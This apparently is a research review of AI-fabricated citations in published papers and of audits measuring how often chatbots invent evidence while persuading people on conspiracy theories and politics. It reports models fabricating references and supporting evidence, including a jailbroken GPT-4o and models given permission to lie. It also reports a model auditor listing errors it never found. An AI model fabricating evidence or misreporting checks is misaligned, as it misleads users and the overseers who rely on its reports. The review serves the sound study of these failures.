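### What peer reviewers and editors missed

Peer reviewers at NeurIPS often missed false references, though they ought to be better than most readers at noticing them, because they are experts in the subject and their job is to find faults. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that GPTZero scanned more than 4,000 papers accepted in 2025 and found over 100 hallucinated references in at least 53 of them. Three or more reviewers had read each paper, and the conference had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations.

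The NeurIPS board replied that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper. Its example was an author who gives a model a partial description of a real work and asks for a formatted reference. This could explain a wrong name or year, but it doesn't explain well the references to works that never existed, which made up most of Ansari's sample.

These numbers don't measure how often reviewers catch false references, because a paper whose reviewers caught one would have been corrected or rejected. Zhao and colleagues got closer by comparing 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published. They estimate that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references were still there. Reviewers, editors and authors therefore caught at most about one in seven, and some of the missing references may have disappeared for unrelated reasons, such as a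 cut to the paragraph that cited them.

Editors have missed false references in their own work too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the editors of a higher education journal co-wrote an editorial with 31 references, at least nine of which did not exist or named the wrong journal or authors. Topaz started his audit after an AI tool inserted a false reference into one of his own manuscripts. The reference got through several rounds of review before an editor caught it, he told CBS News in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

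Reviewers probably miss false references mostly because they don't check them. Bienz and colleagues say that computing papers often have 30 to more than 100 references. False ones tend to be few in any one paper. Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that 91 percent of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two. If one of a paper's 40 references is false, a reviewer who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it. The names in a false reference may not arouse suspicion either. When Zhao and colleagues could match the names in a hallucinated reference to real people, those people had published 68.8 percent more than the people named in comparable genuine references.

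When the *Lancet* audit took place, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the papers with fabricated references, according to University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. CBS News reported that none had been corrected, but the percentage implies that publishers had acted on about 45. In most cases, the publishers had probably never noticed the false references.

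Looking up a reference may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only as references in other papers, so a search for one of these titles returns a result that seems to confirm the work exists. In one case, someone seems to have supplied the missing paper. Bienz and colleagues traced a reference to an article on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload research. The article had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs and empty figures, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

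## How often claims in persuasive conversations are false

Audits have found that when chatbots with their usual safeguards argue against conspiracy theories, between zero and about 5 percent of their claims are false. The share is higher in arguments about politics, where about a fifth of chatbots' claims are inaccurate on average, and more than a third in some experiments. The audits count false claims of every kind, including ordinary mistakes, so they give only a rough idea of how often chatbots invent evidence.

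### The audit of the 2024 debunking dialogues

The lowest figure comes from the 2024 study of debunking dialogues, in which a professional fact-checker rated one of 128 claims (0.8 percent) misleading, none false and the other 127 true. Costello and colleagues used software to group participants' theories by subject, then chose representative conversations from each of the 11 main groups. The fact-checker rated every claim that GPT-4 Turbo made in these conversations and found no political bias.

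The sample was small and probably easier than average for the model. About 1,300 people had the debunking dialogue, so the fact-checker saw roughly 1 percent of the claims. Choosing conversations from the main groups also leaves out theories too unusual to fit one, the ones a model is most likely to get wrong. A press release from the publisher of *Science*, reprinted in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, gives the percentages without the number of claims, so readers could easily think the fact-checker checked every conversation.

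A model that sometimes makes false claims can still make none in a sample of 128. If a share p of its claims is false, and one error doesn't make another more likely, the chance of seeing no errors is

(1 − p)¹²⁸

The chance of finding no false claims drops to 5 percent when p, the share of claims that are false, is about 0.023. The audit is therefore hard to reconcile with a share above 2.3 percent, but it fits any share below that. If the misleading claim counts as an error, the limit rises to about 3.7 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of claims gives a quick estimate of the limit when there are no errors. By that rule, a fact-checker would need to check about 300 claims and find no errors to show that fewer than 1 percent are false.

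Costello and colleagues also cite a separate test in which 2.5 percent of the claims GPT-4 Turbo made when summarizing a text were hallucinations. That rate is close to the upper limit from their own audit, but the tasks differ. A model summarizing a text is given the facts, while the debunking chatbot had to rely on its training for them.

### From claims to conversations

A reader who catches just one false claim might start doubting the rest, so it matters how many conversations contain at least one. That depends on how many claims each conversation contains. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of the paper on bunking and debunking dialogues, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 35 claims per conversation, of which about 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the participant's theory.

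If a share p of claims is false and a conversation contains n of them, the chance of at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a conversation contains 13 claims and each has a 2.3 percent chance of being false, the limit from the 2024 audit, the chance that all 13 are true is 0.977¹³, or about 74 percent. The other 26 percent of conversations would contain at least one false claim. At 4.5 percent, the share that the 2026 paper reports for GPT-4o when debunking, about 45 percent of conversations would contain one.

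These figures are probably too high, because false claims tend to cluster. A model that knows little about a theory is likely to make several errors about it, and building on one error can lead to another. At a false-claim share of 4.5 percent, the average conversation contains about 0.6 false claims (13 × 0.045). If false claims always came in threes, only about 20 percent of conversations would have any. The researchers have put their conversations online, so someone could count how many contain a false claim.

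Clustering also makes the 128-claim audit less informative, because claims from the same conversation are not independent tests. It is safer to count each conversation as one test. The claims came from at least 11 conversations, none of which contained a false claim. Even if the 11 had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with false claims in as many as 24 percent of conversations. The cleanest audit of a debunking chatbot therefore can't rule out the argument's first premise, that these conversations contain fabrications often enough to matter.

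### Later audits of debunking chatbots

For the 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues checked far more conversations, but with software instead of a person. A small OpenAI model split the chatbot's messages into separate claims and discarded opinions and vague statements. Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model with web search, then scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The researchers counted a claim as false if it scored below 40.

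A rate of 4.5 percent would be surprising for the 2024 chatbot. If errors were independent, a model with that rate would make 128 claims without a false one only about 0.3 percent of the time. If errors came in threes, 11 conversations would all contain no false claims about 9 percent of the time, so luck is a possible explanation. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have been less accurate than GPT-4 Turbo, its conversations may have covered harder theories, or the automated checker may have wrongly marked some true claims as false.

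In every experiment except the one with a truth constraint, the researchers explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent supporting evidence, even when it was arguing against the theory. Standard GPT-4o seems to have rarely done so. When the researchers withdrew this permission and added the truth constraint, the share of false claims was still 4.0 percent. The chatbot probably had little need to invent evidence when arguing against the participants' theories, because 91 percent of them were false by the same checker's scores.

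The rate was much higher without safeguards. When the jailbroken version of GPT-4o was debunking, 11.8 percent of its claims were false, again with a cut-off of 40. If its errors were independent, about 80 percent of conversations with 13 claims would contain at least one false claim. The extra training that removed its refusals may have made it more willing to use its permission to lie or less accurate in general, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

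In a fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When the models were told to argue for a conspiracy theory, 40.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, compared with 82.1 percent of Grok 4's and 88.6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's. Only 3.6 percent of GPT-5.2's claims were false, but it usually argued against the theory instead of following the instruction.

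The three high figures overstate how much evidence the models invented, because the audit also counted claims that only stated the theory. If a chatbot writes that the government is spraying chemicals from planes, the checker will mark the sentence as false whether or not the chatbot has invented a study to support it. A chatbot arguing against the theory would write that the government is not doing this, which is true. Some of the difference in false claims between bunking and debunking therefore comes from the position the researchers assigned.

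### Political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of political arguments written by language models. Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, from the cost of living to immigration. In most conditions, a model tried to persuade the participant of an assigned position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o identified 466,769 fact-checkable claims in the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100.

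The average score was 77, and 81 percent of claims scored above 50, the researchers' cut-off for accuracy. The remaining 19 percent is several times the share of false claims in debunking with GPT-4o, partly because the cut-off was higher.

Accuracy varied widely between models. Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, the larger ones were more accurate. But in the second experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. That was about the same share as for a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, and about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older. GPT-4o also became less accurate after updates, with a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower in the March 2025 version than in the August 2024 version.

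Instructing the models to concentrate on facts and evidence made their claims less accurate than instructing them to tell stories, appeal to moral values or use some other strategy. With the fact-based instruction, 62 percent of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in the second experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in the third. Because GPT-4.5 was much more accurate in the third experiment, its 30 percent error rate in the second can't be a fixed property of the model.

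Accuracy may have fallen because a model asked for more facts runs out of ones it knows well, much as small models run out of real references. With the fact-based instruction, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so a typical conversation contained at least nine inaccurate claims instead of about two. Explicitly telling one large Llama model to fabricate raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

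Selecting replies for their persuasiveness also reduced the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a participant's mind most, and sent that one. Training the models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. A persuasive chatbot doesn't have to be inaccurate, but optimizing only for persuasion may unintentionally make it less accurate.

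The side a chatbot argues for can affect its accuracy more than any of the factors above. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for one of two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

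The gap was largest in the United States, where Perplexity's model scored pro-Trump messages 22.5 points lower than pro-Harris ones on a 100-point scale. With standard instructions, the gap was about 6 points in Poland and 2 in Canada, where it grew to about 7 when the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts. In another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the two sides' scores did not differ significantly, and half of all scores were 90 or higher.

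The American chatbots were least accurate at the start. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that the accuracy gap between the two sides fell from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 by the fourth, mainly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate. Even people who leave a conversation early therefore see its least accurate part.

To test whether other models showed the same gap, Lin and colleagues had 12 of them write a first reply to 400 of the American participants. On average, the models scored 49 points lower when arguing for Trump. GPT-4 Turbo, which had made no false claims in the debunking audit, averaged 58 across both sides. The two audits aren't directly comparable, because an average score for whole replies differs from a share of true claims and the audits used different checkers. Still, a good record in debunking doesn't guarantee accuracy in other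 kinds of persuasion.

Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), suggest that the difference comes from "imbalances in what the models 'know'" and persists when the models are instructed to be truthful. Alternatively, the checker may have been biased. To test this, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the checker's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. Their average rating leaned toward agreement for every verdict. This makes gross bias less likely, but it isn't a strong test, because people may accept a reasonable-sounding verdict they wouldn't have reached themselves. Average agreement was also modest, at 4.37 on a 6-point scale.

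### How far to trust the scores

The audits differ in what they scored and in what they counted as false, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Audit | What the checker scored | Checker | What counted as false or inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Every claim in selected conversations | One professional fact-checker | A rating of "false" |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Every fact-checkable claim | GPT-4o with web search | A score of 50 or below |
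| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Whole messages | A Perplexity model with web search | No cut-off, only average scores |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Concrete claims that supported the chatbot's side | A Perplexity model with web search | A score below 40 |

A claim that scores 45 counts as inaccurate in the Levers study but not as false in the 2026 conspiracy study. Many half-right claims could fall between the two studies' cutoffs. If a chatbot writes that steel loses two thirds of its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, when the correct figure is about half, one checker might score the claim 30 because the number is wrong, and another might score it 60 because the general idea is right.

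For the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared their automated checker with two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together. This is good agreement, but it doesn't validate the percentages as well as it might seem to:

- A correlation ignores consistent differences. If the software had scored every message 20 points lower than the people did, the correlation could still be perfect, but far more claims would fall below the cut-off.
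- The researchers chose messages spread evenly across the whole range of accuracy. In real conversations most claims are accurate, and it is harder to rank messages that are all fairly good than to tell good ones from terrible ones.
- All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The checker may work less well on other models, including GPT-4.5, which had one of the worst results.

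Human fact-checkers don't always agree about accuracy either. Lin and colleagues tested Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 207 online articles that three professional fact-checkers had rated for an earlier study. The model's scores correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average, while the professionals' scores correlated with each other at 0.62. The 2024 debunking audit relied on one fact-checker, and a second might well have put a few of the 128 claims in a different category.

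Sonar Pro did better when the answer was clear. Among the 114 articles on which all three professionals agreed, it would score a true article above an untrue one 97 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent among the other 93. The articles are also an imperfect substitute for a chatbot's claims. A Facebook algorithm had flagged them for fact-checking years earlier, and a model with web search could have found other people's verdicts on some of them.

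An automated checker's mistakes matter most when false claims are rare. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1.5 percent of a chatbot's claims are false, and that the checker catches 90 percent of these but also marks 3 percent of the true claims as false. The audit would then report that 4.3 percent of claims were false, and more than two thirds of the claims it marked false would be true. Most of the false claims reported for GPT-4o when debunking could therefore be false alarms. The published rates could also be too low, if the checker misses many false claims. A false-alarm rate of 3 percent could not explain a result of 30 or 40 percent.

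A person could settle this by rechecking the claims that the software marked as false and a random sample of those it passed. At 4.5 percent, the software would mark about 45 of a thousand claims as false, and one fact-checker could recheck those 45 in a few days.

### Inaccurate claims and fabricated ones

The share of false claims can overstate how often a model fabricates evidence. A chatbot that gives last year's unemployment rate as the current one, puts an event in the wrong month or turns "some experts" into "most experts" is inaccurate but hasn't invented any evidence. In GPT-4o's debunking dialogues, 45 percent of conversations contained a false claim. If a quarter of those false claims were fabrications, about 14 percent of conversations would contain a fabrication, assuming that false claims don't cluster in particular conversations. The quarter is a guess, because the published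 audits don't separate fabrications from other errors.

The share of claims rated false can also miss a correct figure attributed to a nonexistent study, especially if the software that extracts the claim drops the attribution. In one example that Lin and colleagues published, a pro-Harris message cited the Pew Research Center for the share of Americans who think a woman president would handle education better. The checker received the whole message, including the attribution, and gave it an accuracy score of 100.

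The scores also don't reliably detect paltering. Another message in the same set argued against a tax proposal that the chatbot attributed to Kamala Harris. The checker described the message as biased and focused on the proposal's drawbacks, but still gave it 95 because the individual facts were correct. A reader who later learned the other side of the story might feel deceived, despite the message's nearly perfect score.

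### Language models as judges of evidence

Two studies from 2026 give further reason to doubt automated audits. Bad statistics can sway a language model's judgments, and models can report the results of checks they haven't carried out.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models an office message thread in which four sources made different estimates of the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the rest and sometimes backed its estimate with impossible statistics. For instance, it claimed a 95 percent confidence interval (the range that should contain the true value) of 74.97 to 75.03 percent, from a sample of 2,400. The standard error for a sample of that size is

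√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 percentage points, which gives an interval about 3.5 points wide. The claimed interval is nearly 60 times too narrow.

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models this claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, the models nearly always found the flaw. Even the best model found a subtler flaw, in a marketing example, only 23 percent of the time. When the models saw all four sources together, they gave even the obvious fabrications a lot of weight. On average across the examples, adding impossible statistics to a source's message increased its influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one interval suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source significant weight.

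For two of the six models, Pradhan and Goley's results are more encouraging than their conclusion that telling models to check the numbers only makes them distrust everything. The researchers measured a source's influence on a scale from 0 (the model followed the other sources) to 1 (it followed this one). When they gave GPT-5.4 a checklist naming the exact flaws to look for, the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and that of valid statistics by only 0.04. For Claude Opus 4.5, the falls were 0.39 and 0.18. These results are probably better than anyone could expect in practice, because a real auditor wouldn't know the flaws in advance.

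The checkers in the persuasion audits scored a single claim or message and could search the web, whereas Pradhan and Goley supplied all the sources and allowed no search. If a chatbot invents the temperature at which steel weakens, a checker with web access can find the right number in an engineering reference, even if the invented one doesn't look odd. The checker is more likely to be misled when web pages disagree and a false one includes a sample size and a precise result. It then has to weigh several sources, and the six models failed at that task. False claims from the withdrawn KPMG report, for example, had already spread to news sites and other chatbots. The experiment can't measure how often such conflicts mislead a checker that can search the web.

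For *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers, such as misspellings, reversed conclusions and absurd phrases, and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model found 18 of 30 planted errors in the first two batches of papers but only 4 of 144 in the next six. For the later batches, it reported no difficulty and listed errors that weren't in the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and explanations.

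Failure to open the files is a more plausible cause of the collapse than larger batches, the main explanation Parekh and colleagues give. The later batches contained 8 papers each, hardly more than an earlier batch of 7 in which the model had found 15 of 21 errors. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of batch size from that of failed retrieval. They also tested only one model and ran each test once.

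This has limited relevance to the persuasion audits, where the checkers worked on much smaller pieces of text. But web-connected checkers also need to open pages, and one that fails to might produce a score from memory, with a convincing explanation, instead of reporting the failure. Hackenburg and colleagues asked their checker to link to its sources, so a person could at least open a sample and see whether they support the scores.

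Parekh and colleagues recommend using ordinary software to confirm that every reported error appears in the document. A similar program could check persuasive conversations by searching databases and full texts for every study, report and quotation a chatbot cites. A person would then examine any the program couldn't find. This would give the first direct count of fabricated evidence in these conversations, which accuracy scores can't provide.

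## Whether invented evidence persuades better than accurate evidence

A chatbot that invents evidence could be persuasive for two reasons. The first is that invented evidence can support a conclusion more strongly than accurate evidence does. In an argument about the September 11 attacks, for example, a chatbot that sticks to the facts can say that steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, while one that invents evidence could say nine tenths and cite a laboratory test that nobody ran. The second is that readers respond to the number of claims, and a chatbot that makes more claims will get more of them wrong. In that case, the false claims are a by-product of making many claims, and they persuade no better than true ones would.

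If lies persuade better than accurate claims, an honest debunking chatbot will change fewer minds than a dishonest one. If false claims are only a by-product, its builder can forbid invention without losing much persuasive power, as long as the chatbot has enough true claims to make instead. The evidence mostly supports the by-product explanation, at least for chatbots that argue for something true, although several of the tests are weaker than they look.

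### An early result in favour of deception

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which tested whether newer Claude models change people's minds more than older ones. The models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, mostly on policy questions where few people have firm views, such as whether emotional AI companions need regulation. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated the claim again.

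In Anthropic's study, each model wrote arguments under four sets of instructions. One asked for a compelling case, one for expert rhetoric and one for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources, and the arguments written under it were the most persuasive overall. Anthropic suggested that people may accept information without checking it.

The study wasn't designed to test whether lies persuade better, although this result looks like support for that idea. Three people rated each argument, giving 168 ratings for each model under each set of instructions. Anthropic reports significance tests only for differences between models, not between instructions, so the deceptive arguments' lead could be partly luck. Anthropic also didn't report how many claims the arguments contained or how many were false. Permission to invent may simply have led the models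 to include more statistics and sources.

The 250-word limit may also have favoured invention. It restricts how many claims a writer can make, so the best way to be more persuasive is to make each claim stronger, whereas a chatbot in an open-ended conversation can add more claims.

### Asking a model for lies

In the Levers study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, to persuade some participants in conversation with facts and evidence, and told it to use fabricated information with others. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points, and the persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller on the 100-point scale. That difference was not statistically significant (p = .157), so the study found no detectable gain from telling the model to fabricate.

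Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product. But the instruction barely changed what participants read. In a conversation with ten claims, 2.5 percentage points is a quarter of one claim. The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 0.3. At the upper end, replacing one true claim with a false one would add more than a full point, when the average claim in the study was worth about 0.3. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a false claim is several times as persuasive as a true one, but it does suggest that telling a model like this to lie would make it little more persuasive.

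The researchers also compared all the conditions in their experiments, meaning the many combinations of model, training and instructions. They estimated an equation of the form

attitude change = a + b × (total claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

Here b is the effect of one more accurate claim, b + c is the effect of one more inaccurate claim, and c is the difference between them. c is positive if inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones, zero if they are a by-product and persuade equally well, and negative if readers recognize some of them as false.

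None of the three experiments produced a significantly positive c. This is better evidence than the fabrication test in one respect, because accuracy varied much more between conditions. But the conditions with the most claims also tended to have the largest share of inaccurate ones, so the effect of making more claims is hard to separate from the effect of inaccuracy. The researchers also didn't assign accuracy at random, so more accurate models may have differed in other ways that affected their persuasiveness.

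Another result from the study fits the by-product explanation. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate but did not measurably change how persuasive the models were (a gain of 0.26 points, p = .23).

### How much the number of claims matters

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, predicts persuasiveness much better than accuracy does. Across the eight persuasive strategies in the Levers study, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of attitude change. The strategy that relied on facts moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Claim density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75 percent among models that developers such as OpenAI had trained for conversation.

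In the published version of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. These moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. They also produced far more claims (22.5 per conversation instead of 5.6), and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16 percent. At 0.30 points each, the 16.9 extra claims would account for about 5.1 points of the 6.5-point gain, even if false claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones.

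Claim density explains only part of the persuasive effect, however. Choosing the replies that another model predicted would be most persuasive increased the open models' effect by 2.3 points, but it added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about a third of a point. The rest of the increase must have come from some other difference in the replies. The chosen replies were also slightly less accurate, so the study doesn't rule out that more striking invented claims contributed.

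In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied claim density by comparing language models with people. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals in writing, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders were ordinary people, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

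The models persuaded people more than any of these groups did, and beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers made the models reply about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. The models then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and they did no better than debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching.

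This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the slow or fast model. But slowing the models not only reduced the number of claims but also shortened the messages and lengthened the pauses, which gave participants more time to think of objections. When the researchers included both the number of claims and the number of words in one statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. That makes length alone a less likely explanation, but it doesn't account for the effect of the pauses.

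The researchers compared average results across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders to see whether accuracy mattered. The number of claims a group made explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Leaving out the false claims made the prediction worse, which suggests that they helped persuade people too.

Thirteen groups are very few for this purpose. By a standard approximation, an R² of 0.75 from 13 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.92, and one or two inaccurate but persuasive models could account for the gap. But another analysis in the paper supports the same conclusion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion, as they would be if c in the equation above were close to zero.

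Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or the length alone may make the case look strong. If length is what counts, an invented claim should persuade as well as an accurate one, but no better. If people need the one argument that answers their own doubt, invention could help a great deal when no true answer is available, as often happens when a participant brings up an obscure detail with a debunking chatbot.

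Beliefs based on invented evidence might also fade faster than those based on accurate evidence, as people come across better information. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. They didn't report separate results for accurate and inaccurate conversations, so the drop doesn't show whether the effect of false claims fades faster.

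### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The experiments by Costello and colleagues compare truth and falsehood more directly, because the same model argued for a conspiracy theory with some people ("bunking") and against it with others ("debunking"). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for belief and doubt. A model restated the theory in one sentence, and only people who rated that sentence between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned them to bunking or debunking. A typical conversation lasted between five and six minutes in the first three experiments and nearly ten in the fourth.

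Most of the theories were false, so bunking usually meant arguing for a false conclusion and debunking usually meant arguing for a true one. The model had permission to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Model | Belief change, bunking | Belief change, debunking | False claims, bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, jailbroken (1st experiment) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard (2nd) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
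| GPT-4o with a truth constraint (3rd) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (4th) | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (4th) | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (4th) | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the white trails behind aircraft were "chemtrails", chemicals spread by the government to control people's behaviour. They initially rated their belief at 49 out of 100. GPT-4o, with its usual safeguards in place, endorsed the theory and supplied evidence that the study's checker later rated false. The participant remarked that the spraying seemed to affect more than behaviour, and later wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. Their rating rose to 99, then fell to 10 after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

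This participant's rating rose by 50 points, about four times the average increase in that experiment. The invented evidence may not have caused the rise, because the chatbot spent the whole conversation supporting an idea that the participant already half believed.

On average, bunking and debunking were about equally effective in the first two experiments. They differed by 1.5 and 1.0 points, in opposite directions, and neither difference was significant. About a quarter of the bunking claims were false, so a large advantage for either false or accurate evidence should have produced a clearer difference. But the bunking chatbot also confirmed participants' suspicions, since they had chosen theories they found partly credible, while the debunking one contradicted them. People may welcome confirmation more, which could have hidden a real advantage for accurate evidence.

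Debunking did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people in debunking dialogues moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7 percent in bunking dialogues. The rating scale may explain part of this gap. Bunking couldn't raise belief by 40 points in anyone who started above 60, and debunking couldn't lower it by 40 in anyone who started below 40. The average starting belief was 55, so the scale probably limited more people in the bunking dialogues.

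Results for the three newer models in the table don't suggest that making more false claims increases persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of false claims when bunking, twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest. Yet Gemini had the smallest effect and Claude the largest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini's effect was smaller partly because it didn't always argue for the theory. It tried to in 88 percent of conversations, compared with 97 percent for Claude.

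The newer models' results fit the claim-density explanation better. Their conversations contained about 48 claims on average, compared with 35 for GPT-4o, and the three newer models in the table generally moved beliefs further. In the first two experiments, standard GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation and the jailbroken version about 820, but both made around 13 concrete, relevant claims and had similar effects.

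When debunking, the jailbroken version of GPT-4o had more than twice the standard version's share of false claims, but it lowered belief slightly less. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and retraining may have changed the model's arguments in other ways. Still, these results give people who build debunking chatbots no reason to think that inventing evidence would make debunking more effective.

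The fourth experiment found a much larger difference between bunking and debunking in what people were willing to post. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, the proportion who would share a supporting post didn't change significantly with Gemini. It rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, and these increases were not quite significant.

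Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when they might spread something false. Embarrassment could also explain the results, because someone who has come to think a conspiracy theory is probably true may still not want to say so publicly. Either way, invented evidence that changes private beliefs may spread less than accurate evidence does. However, the posts were hypothetical, because the researchers didn't think it was ethical to have people publish conspiracy theories.

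### What a truth constraint changed

With the truth constraint in the third experiment, bunking raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, and the share of false claims in bunking dialogues fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 without the constraint.

Costello and colleagues attribute the fall in bunking largely to conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. This happened 14.8 percent of the time. In many of these conversations the model began setting out accurate information and ended up arguing the other side, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. But their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. If x is the average change in the other 85.2 percent of conversations, then

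0.852x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.6

which gives an x of about 7.9. Bunking therefore lost about 4 points because the model's arguments for the theory were less effective, and another 3 or so because it sometimes didn't make them.

The 4-point loss is the best evidence in these experiments that inventing claims makes an argument more persuasive, and it applies to arguments for conclusions that are mostly false. A shortage of claims doesn't obviously explain the loss. GPT-4o made an average of 12.0 concrete, relevant claims per conversation when instructed to be truthful and 12.6 otherwise, though these averages combine bunking and debunking. The true claims that support a false theory may be less convincing than the ones a model can make up. The instruction may also have led the model to express more doubt or mention evidence on the other side, which could weaken an argument even if the claims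 stayed the same.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited the third group separately, and its members were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the second. They also didn't preregister this experiment, although it followed the preregistered plan for the second experiment except for the model's instructions. The fall in bunking is probably too large for these problems to explain all of it.

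The debunking result is less informative than it looks. Costello and colleagues describe the effects in the three experiments as statistically equivalent, but finding no significant difference doesn't prove there is none. Their confidence intervals imply that the constraint could have reduced the debunking effect by as much as 5 points or increased it by about 1. More importantly, few of the claims in the debunking dialogues were false even without the constraint, so adding it couldn't have had much effect. The experiment shows that a builder can probably add such a rule safely, but it doesn't show whether a debunker would persuade more people by freely inventing evidence.

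GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved as if it had a built-in truth constraint. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it tried to do so in only 21.4 percent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent and declined to take part in 15.6 percent. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average, slightly more than when GPT-4o was told to debunk.

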